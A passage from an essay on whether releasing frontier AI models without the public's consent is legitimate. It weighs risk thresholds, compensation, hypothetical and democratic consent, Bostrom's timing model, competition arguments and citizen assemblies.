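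Aaronson then asks a harder question: by what right does anyone take these models away, now that people have seen what they can do? A patient whose cure arrives five years late because of a ban didn't consent to the ban either. He points to the campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who were certain they were saving the world. He believes they increased fossil fuel use and so worsened climate change.

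If delay counts as imposing a risk, and everyone can veto risks imposed on them, then the government wrongs somebody whatever it does, because the patient can veto the ban and her neighbour can veto the release. Defenders of the consent argument can avoid this by distinguishing between endangering someone and failing to help her. The man with the revolver endangers his victim, while a developer that keeps a model to itself leaves the patient as ill as she was. Many people accept this distinction, but it fits a company that chooses not to release a model better than a government that stops a company from releasing one.

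### How large is too large?

The simplest way to defend step 1 is to stress that it covers only serious risks. Cooking and driving could then be permissible because the risk they pose to any particular neighbour is so small.

Drivers in the United States kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year, or about 1 for every 34,000 of the country's roughly 240 million drivers. The chance that one particular driver kills one particular person out of 350 million is therefore about 1 in 12 trillion a year. Releasing a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone imposes that same risk on each person, which is about 12 million times the risk from the driver. A risk threshold could therefore easily allow the driving and forbid the release.

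The result changes if we count all the drivers together. Their combined chance of killing a particular pedestrian is about 1 in 50,000 a year, which is 20 times the risk from the release. A defender of the threshold has to explain why we should count drivers one at a time. One possible reason is that each driver makes a separate decision, while the release is a single decision by one company. But this would reward splitting decisions up, since ten companies could each stay just below the limit and together impose almost ten times the permitted risk.

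Applying a risk threshold would also require someone to measure the risk. Anthropic's highest figure for a catastrophe with a new biological or chemical weapon is 400 times its lowest, so if the threshold fell between them, nobody could tell from these figures whether the risk exceeded it.

Another approach is to look at how carefully someone acts. Aaron Lercher, writing about pollution, defends a right that others not impose risks on us negligently, recklessly or intentionally, except to prevent such risks. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit doesn't violate this right, but a drunk driver does, even if he gets home without an accident. This approach avoids paralysis, but it also makes consent much less important, because a careful developer wouldn't have to ask anyone. The dispute would then be about whether the developer had taken enough care, and it couldn't plead ignorance, because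 it knows about the danger of catastrophe.

### A fair exchange of risks

Despite the veto problem, Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. He thinks others may override it only when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Two motorists put each other at risk, but if both gain more from the freedom to drive than they lose, neither has a complaint.

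This is the best reply because it explains why driving is acceptable and why it sometimes isn't. A town that let rich residents race through a poor district where nobody owned a car would fail Hansson's test, even if the total benefits exceeded the total harm.

Frontier AI passes part of this test more easily than its critics admit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release lowers a Kenyan woman's chance of dying next year by 3 in a million through better medicines and raises it by 1 in a million through a possible catastrophe. She gains overall, even though she has never used the model and nobody asked for her consent.

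But she might gain more from a later release. If another six months of testing would cut the added risk from 1 to 0.2 in a million and reduce the medical benefit from 3 to 2.7 in a million, her net gain would rise from 2 to 2.5 in a million. A system that works to her advantage should presumably take the later release into account, particularly when the company has a commercial reason to prefer the early date.

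The exchange also has to be fair. The model might save ten times as many lives per million people in California as in Kenya, because Californian hospitals can afford the new medicines, and it might make the developer's shareholders rich. The Kenyan woman would bear the same risk of catastrophe as the Californians and the shareholders for a much smaller gain. She also cannot impose a comparable risk on them in return, as motorists do on each other.

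It seems more reasonable to judge a release by what it adds than by the benefits of modern technology as a whole. A defender of the developers could argue that AI is part of that larger system, which has given nearly everyone vaccines and electric light. But almost any new technology would pass that test, and the Kenyan woman could keep her vaccines without the release. Extinction also fits poorly into any system of exchange, since people accept today's losses partly because they or their children can expect later gains, which extinction would prevent.

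### Treating a release as an experiment

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel starts from the fact that nobody can know all the effects of a new technology before people use it. Introducing it is therefore a kind of experiment on society, and we should judge it as we judge experiments on people. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions, based on the principles of medical ethics. They fall into four groups:

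- **Avoiding harm:** those in charge should have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They should contain and monitor the risks, expand gradually, be able and willing to stop, and avoid making society dependent on the technology or less resilient.
- **Doing good:** it should be reasonable to expect benefits for society, and it should be clear who is responsible for what.
- **Respecting autonomy:** people should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and democratically legitimate bodies should approve it.
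- **Justice:** the risks and benefits should be fairly distributed, vulnerable people should have extra protection or gain more, and harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Van de Poel replaces individual informed consent with information, influence, democratic approval and the ability to withdraw. Together, these are meant to protect people without giving each of them a veto.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview meets several of the conditions for avoiding harm. The company expanded access gradually and learned something from tests before release, though the tests that reached other companies' systems were not well contained. It withdrew two later models in June 2026, which shows that a developer can stop a deployment, though not if it has published the model's weights.

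The conditions on autonomy are mostly unmet. Developers publish a good deal of information, but few of the people at risk will read a system card. No elected body approved the release of Mythos Preview, and the American government has published no standard for using its informal power over releases. Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet, because someone who deletes ChatGPT from her phone would still be exposed to a pandemic that AI helped cause.

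How much the lack of consent matters depends on the danger. If the worst plausible outcome were a week of failed card payments, it would be reasonable to let people object afterwards and have the company compensate them. When the harm could be irreversible, asking for approval afterwards is useless, and so is promising to stop the experiment once it has gone wrong. Meeting the other conditions doesn't make up for this.

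### Paying people instead of asking them

If a developer can't get everyone's consent, perhaps it could pay them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, who thought individual rights leave very little for a state to do, considers several policies for acts that might violate someone's rights. Society could forbid the act, allow it if whoever does it compensates the people who actually suffer harm, or require payment to everyone exposed to the risk, including those who are never harmed.

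Requiring compensation instead of consent avoids paralysis, because Thomson can use her stove without asking, provided she pays for any damage. Nozick first objects that if the law let people break your arm as long as they paid you afterwards, you would live in constant fear, and paying the people whose arms were broken would do nothing for those who had only been afraid. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with relying on compensation.

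Paying only those who suffer harm fails most clearly for death and extinction, because the dead can't receive the money. Nozick accepts that a policy of allowing acts in return for compensation can't cover injuries that no one can compensate for. The policy also fails when the developer has too little money to compensate victims fully. In the hypothetical trillion-dollar accident, victims would recover at most 13% of their losses.

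Paying people in advance looks more promising, because everyone would still be alive to receive the money. A government might charge a developer $80 billion for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If the developer paid that amount to the public, everyone in the world would get $10. But anyone who would have refused the deal for $10 still gets no choice, so this is a forced purchase at a price set by someone else. If the developer instead paid each person what they would accept, it could offer the poor much less, so endangering Kenyans would be cheaper than endangering Americans.

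No developer could pay everyone for bearing a large risk. At the same rate, compensating people for a 2% chance of killing everyone would cost $200,000 per person, or $1.6 quadrillion in total, which is more than ten times what the world produces in a year. People not yet born couldn't collect compensation, and if a release changes who is born, the non-identity problem makes it unclear whether the developer owes them any.

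### Two per cent

In the same 2023 post, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name comes from the German legend of Faust, a scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own parameter might be as high as 2%.

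Aaronson explains in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that this was the risk he would tolerate, not the risk he predicted. Some readers had mistaken it for his estimate of the danger. At the time, he also put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. By September 2026 he was much more alarmed, so the 2% should not be read as his current view. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) concedes that he was wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was right.

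A 2% risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Accepting that risk isn't absurd for someone who expects enormous benefits, though it sounds monstrous. In one of Jones's models, people would accept a one-off risk of up to 4.9% in return for much faster growth. Aaronson's bargain is more unusual, since many people would not risk their children's lives at all to find out what came before the Big Bang. Faust pledges only his own soul, but someone who acts on a Faust parameter of 2% imposes that risk on everyone, including people whose own figure is zero.

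Häggström declines to give his own figure. He says only that it is far below the current danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. His main warning is about using such a figure to approve releases one at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6, for the next Claude and for the next Gemini, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. For a risk *p* on each of *n* releases, the total is

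chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 35 releases at 2% each, that is

1 − 0.98^35 = 0.51, or 51%

If five developers each released a new model every ten weeks, they would reach 35 releases in about 16 months. The calculation is a warning about the rule rather than a forecast, since no developer claims that its releases carry anything like a 2% risk of extinction. At a one-in-a-million risk per release, the combined risk from 35 releases would be only about 1 in 29,000.

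It also assumes that the risks are independent, so that surviving one release is no evidence about the next. This is doubtful, because developers use similar methods. Suppose there is a 2% chance that their shared methods have a fatal flaw, and any such flaw would appear at the first release. If the first model is safe, the other 34 will be too, so the total risk across all 35 releases is still 2%.

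A less extreme case may be more realistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the models are harmless and a 50% chance that each release carries a 4% risk. The first release again has an average risk of 2%, but the total risk over 35 releases is 38% instead of 51%. Each release that goes well is evidence that the models are harmless. After 35 safe releases, the risk of the next one would be about 0.8%.

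Häggström's critics could fairly use this argument, but it works only if the new models resemble the old ones. Developers release a new model because it can do more, and a safe record with weaker models is limited evidence about a stronger one. A flaw that appears only above a certain level of ability would not show up in the earlier record. If the risk starts at 2% and grows by a twentieth with each release, the 35th release carries a risk of about 10.5%, and the combined risk across all 35 is about 85%.

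A society willing to accept a 2% risk would therefore do better to apply that limit to the whole series of releases. Spread evenly over 35 independent releases, the limit would allow each a risk of about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700. Somebody would then have to divide the allowance among rival companies in several countries and stop any release after the 35th.

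## Could people be taken to have agreed, or be asked to?

Someone can accept that consent matters and still defend releasing frontier models. More than a billion people use them every week, which looks like a form of agreement. People who don't use them might approve if they understood what AI could do for them, and many of them live under governments that could approve on their behalf.

### Does using a chatbot count as agreeing?

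Ordering dinner counts as agreeing to pay only because the diner knows the restaurant will charge her and she is free to leave. People who use ChatGPT know that it sometimes gets things wrong, but using it doesn't count as agreeing to any added risk of a pandemic. Most have probably never considered whether ChatGPT makes a pandemic more likely, OpenAI doesn't ask them about that when they sign up, and closing their accounts wouldn't protect them.

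In 1748 the philosopher David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He thought you might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. The six in seven people worldwide who don't use ChatGPT are in much the same position as that man, and so are its users where a catastrophe is concerned.

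Accepting the benefits of AI may not amount to agreeing to its risks. Nozick imagines that your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street. You often enjoy listening, but he denies that you owe them a day of your time when your turn comes, because you never agreed to the scheme. A patient who takes a drug that researchers found with a model's help has agreed to even less, since she may not know that AI was involved.

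A more sophisticated argument is that consent can be inferred from the risks people accept elsewhere. About 1 in 9,000 Americans dies on the roads each year and people still drive, so, on this argument, they would accept a one-in-a-million risk from AI. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines this kind of reasoning for deliberate changes to the climate, which would also affect everyone on Earth. The reasoning requires an objective way to measure whether two technologies are equally risky, and nobody has one when the probabilities are unknown. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and across areas of life, and it lets whoever has the measure decide for everyone else without asking them.

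Using a model may show that someone accepts the product's ordinary faults, but it is very weak evidence that they have agreed to a catastrophic risk.

### What people would choose if they didn't know who they were

Hypothetical consent rests on what people would agree to, not on anything they have done. A surgeon can rely on it when a patient is unconscious, but most people exposed to AI could answer for themselves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, not even a weak one. Wong adds that if good reasons make the hypothetical agreement binding, a government could give those reasons without appealing to consent. That seems right, but imagining what people would agree to can still be a useful test of whether a policy is fair.

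The economist John Harsanyi proposed one such test in the 1950s. Choose a policy as if you had an equal chance of being anyone it affects. If you are rational and care only about yourself, he argued, you will choose the policy with the highest average well-being:

average well-being = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

where each *u* is one person's expected well-being and *n* is the number of people.

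Suppose a release will give everyone one extra year of healthy life if it goes well and will kill everyone if it goes badly. People have 40 years left on average. If well-being is simply years of life, the chooser accepts a risk *p* of the bad outcome when

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 40

which means any risk below 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. The answer would be lower if the chooser might also turn out to be someone not yet born, who would gain nothing from the extra year and never live if the release went badly.

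Harsanyi's test also lets many small gains outweigh a few deaths. If 970 people in 1,000 gain two years each and the other 30 lose 40 years each, the average lifespan rises by about nine months, so the chooser accepts. John Rawls, who made this kind of thought experiment famous, believed that people who didn't know their place in society would protect the worst-off instead of risking a bad outcome for a higher average.

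T. M. Scanlon rejects any adding up of gains and losses. Under his view, contractualism, an act is right only if it can be justified to each person affected. If one woman will die unless we help her, no number of other people's headaches can outweigh her claim. But his followers disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will lose.

Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) is the best-known defence of judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example before criticising it. In it, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves every child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

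Call full health 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. For any one child, the first vaccine is worth 8 and the second is worth

0.999 × 10 = 9.99

A doctor treating only that child would choose the second vaccine. Frick argues that the same reasoning applies to all million children, because the doctor can truthfully tell each family that it was the best choice for their child. Someone who judges by outcomes would choose the first vaccine, since a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally judged risks by outcomes but changed his mind, crediting Frick.

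Rüger replies with 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the others of heavy glass. You must let a villain shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with injuries that reduce their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, both views tell you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected loss is

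10 × 1/26 = 0.38 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box

0.5 × 25/26 = 0.48 if he shoots at the others

Frick's view now implies that you should let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why it should matter that the glass is opaque, and it is hard to disagree.

For AI, the choice of view matters most when a release brings only convenience. If it saves everyone an hour a week but leads to one death, the person who dies has the strongest complaint, and judging by outcomes would forbid the release however small her risk was beforehand. The same reasoning would seem to forbid most new roads. If the release also leads to new medicines, someone who would have died without them has an equally strong complaint against delay.

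Judging by prospects is more favourable to developers, but it requires more of them than they might expect. Every child in Frick's example has the same odds, whereas AI might improve the prospects of a 70-year-old with cancer and worsen those of a healthy 20-year-old, who could then object. As *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues, this view also can't explain why victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated. It implies that the warehouse owner has no complaint when his medicine spoils if his prospects were good when the developer released the model.

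*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, under which only objective risk, not ignorance, weakens a complaint. Zeta's complaint would stay at full strength in the opaque box because she was always going to be the one who died. A hidden flaw in a model may be similar. If the flaw is already there at release, a developer's estimate of 2% describes only what the developer knows.

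### The deaths that delay would allow

Nobody consented to dying of cancer or old age either, and a long delay could mean that more people die of them. Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His subject is AI far more capable than people, which he thinks could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

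Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy if the risk *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

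which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits compare launching now with never launching. The more realistic question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* measures how fast it falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence (2.5%, which gives 40 years of life on average) and *m*₁ afterwards (0.07%). If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for different starting risks:

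| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if it is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. But the table doesn't show how much risk remains at launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula always has people accept a launch once the chance that everyone dies has fallen to about 19%, or immediately if it is already lower.

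The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year also makes delay look worse than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, because many people are young and will live for decades. With 0.8% in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. Reaching that level from a starting risk of 20% would take around a decade instead of eight months.

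If the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, Bostrom's basic model favours launching at once, but it favours never launching if people discount future years of life at 3%. He also tests risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot. Risk aversion mostly lengthens the best delay, though not dramatically.

A more elaborate version assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. Even on Bostrom's own assumptions, then, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

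Bostrom also finds that people's interests conflict. Those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching sooner. This is a serious challenge to the assumption that caution protects the vulnerable. The conflict also makes hypothetical consent harder to claim, because a launch date that suits the average person could be decades too late for some and far too early for others.

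### What the patient wants

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks an ordinary person would find it crazy to accept a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. He rejects the paternalism of imposing such a risk on people to give them longer lives, on the theory that they don't know their own interests. He wants the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

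Häggström's guess about ordinary people may be wrong, particularly about people who are dying, but a poll could test it. It also shows that the comparison with surgery leaves out consent. Even a surgeon who was certain that an operation would help would need the patient's signature. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong makes this objection, adding that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A calculation based on their own years of life leaves out most of this.

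Another reader says the conclusion is almost built into the assumptions. If only the lifespans of people now alive matter, and only AI can greatly extend them, a large gamble on AI naturally looks worthwhile. Bostrom answers that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He accepts that better anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer delay.

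A third objection is that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Bostrom's simplest calculation counts failure as zero years of life. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the good years are good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

Bostrom is right that the present isn't safe and that nobody chose it, but his figures don't apply to the models now on sale. Preventing nearly all deaths worldwide would save about 62 million lives a year, but no developer claims that its next release will do that. Bostrom himself doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people. A developer that wants to argue that delay would lead to deaths should estimate how many lives the particular release would save, and how many of those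 it would still save if it came six months later.

### Can a government agree for everyone?

Democracies often accept risks without asking each citizen. Parliaments approve nuclear power stations, and people who voted against the governing party have to live near them too. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, defend this approach for proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They reject the claim that this technology is inherently incompatible with democracy, partly because democratic decisions don't have to result from public deliberation.

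Wong explains that people disagree about consent because they hold different views of democracy. Those who think citizens should take part directly in decisions tend to demand everyone's explicit consent. Those who favour representative democracy may be satisfied if people accept the institutions that decide. So anyone who calls a release illegitimate merely because individuals couldn't vote on it must first defend a particular view of democracy.

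Congress, however, has neither approved frontier AI models nor set a limit on their risk. Its failure to pass a law is poor evidence that Americans accept the risk, especially when polls show most want stricter rules. Wong also notes that a legitimate institution can still make an illegitimate decision. Häggström calls for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met.

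Even a clear vote in Congress would represent only about 4% of the world's population. It could bind an American who voted for the losing side, but not a Kenyan, who has no vote in American elections. Wong discusses a proposal by David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer that decisions about the climate are legitimate if they come from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No such institution exists for AI.

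Governments might sometimes be entitled to ignore a refusal. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that countries have no right to block solar geoengineering if they are the main source of the emissions that made it necessary. If the same principle applied to AI, it would strengthen Kenya's position, since Kenya has done almost nothing to create the risk. The countries where the developers are based would have the weakest right to refuse an international limit.

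Wong describes how to choose a form of consent by starting from the technology and the beliefs of the people affected, rather than from a theory of democracy. This approach is more useful than looking for a single rule, because a national regulator's approval might be enough for a model that can do only minor, local damage but not for one that endangers every country.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

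The argument developers use most is about competition. If a careful company stops, they argue, the public will face the same danger from a careless one, so people might prefer the careful company to continue. Anthropic gave competition as the reason for dropping its promise to pause.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone more enthusiastic, so taking it might well lead to fewer weapons. Many people still think it would be acceptable for George to refuse, and if he accepted, that wouldn't mean the weapons' future victims had consented.

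The argument also depends on what the careful company's release changes. Suppose its model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a rival's carries a 2% risk. If the risks are independent and both companies release their models, the total is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%

The careful company has made the public less safe unless it also cuts the rival's risk by about half, which would only bring the total back to 2%. That could happen if the rival copied the careful company's safeguards, or if the careful company's influence led to a better law. But the rival's risk could also rise if it cut its own tests short to keep up.

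Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, such as work moving to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret military programmes. This supports the developers to some extent. But he finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions and resumes when a competitor catches up. He thinks any such lead is only months long. A company with a three-month lead can therefore cite competition as a reason not to stop for two years, but competition doesn't prevent it from waiting two months.

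Every competing company can make this argument, and each would be partly describing a problem it helps cause. A company that sincerely believes the argument should support rules that bind all of them, as Amodei did in November when he proposed legislation for frontier developers. The argument can sometimes show that a release is the least bad option, but not that anyone agreed to the release. It also gives developers a reason to help governments ask people for their agreement.

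### How to ask

Sweden has shown that people can be asked about a serious and long-lasting risk. In 1992 the company responsible for its nuclear waste invited municipalities to volunteer for studies of their bedrock. After the studies, two in the north, Storuman and Malå, voted in referendums against going further, and the company left. It eventually chose a site in Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station. The local council, which had a veto, voted in favour in 2020, and the national government approved the site in 2022.

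Östhammar hired its own experts with money from a fund that the nuclear operators pay into, so it didn't have to rely on the company's word. The company also agreed to spend about three-quarters of a large development package in Oskarshamn, the finalist that didn't get the waste, which made it harder to see the money as a bribe.

A similar process for AI could make developers pay for experts whom they don't choose. Those experts would have to tell people more than that the risk is "low". People could reasonably accept the risk of a catastrophe with a new biological or chemical weapon at Anthropic's lowest estimate and refuse it at the highest, so they would need to know the whole range and who disputes it. They would also need to know what harm a delay would cause, including estimates of how many people would die because medicines arrived later.

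The option to refuse is harder to copy. Storuman could say no because the waste could go somewhere else, but a Kenyan refusal wouldn't keep a pandemic out of Kenya if the model were on sale in California. To protect the country that refuses, a refusal has to affect the release everywhere. Giving every country an absolute veto would bring back paralysis. As a compromise, refusal could trigger a delay, so that a release without broad support had to wait six months for more testing before anyone could propose it again.

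Foreigners could have a voice through an assembly chosen by lottery from the whole world. In 2021 organisers brought together 100 people this way, mostly online, to discuss the climate crisis before the UN summit in Glasgow. An assembly of 1,000 would include about 42 Americans and 7 Kenyans. Members could question developers and their critics for several weeks, which voters in a referendum can't do. But the 2021 assembly had no power over governments, and one for AI would need a treaty or national laws to give its decisions any effect.

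The assembly would also have to work much faster than Sweden did. Almost 30 years passed between the company's first invitation and the final approval, whereas Anthropic released two leading models in ten weeks. The assembly couldn't study every model, but once a year it could decide how much total risk to accept from all releases. An independent regulator would then divide that allowance among the developers and refuse any release that would exceed its developer's share. Members would still rely on the regulator's estimates, so they should be able to see them and reopen the decision if they changed.

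The United States and China would have to enforce any limit on the developers based there, and neither seems likely to let a world assembly stop a release any time soon. They could start with an advisory assembly. A developer would publish its risk estimates, answer the assembly's questions and wait for its verdict before releasing a model. If it released the model against the assembly's advice, it could no longer claim that people would have agreed.
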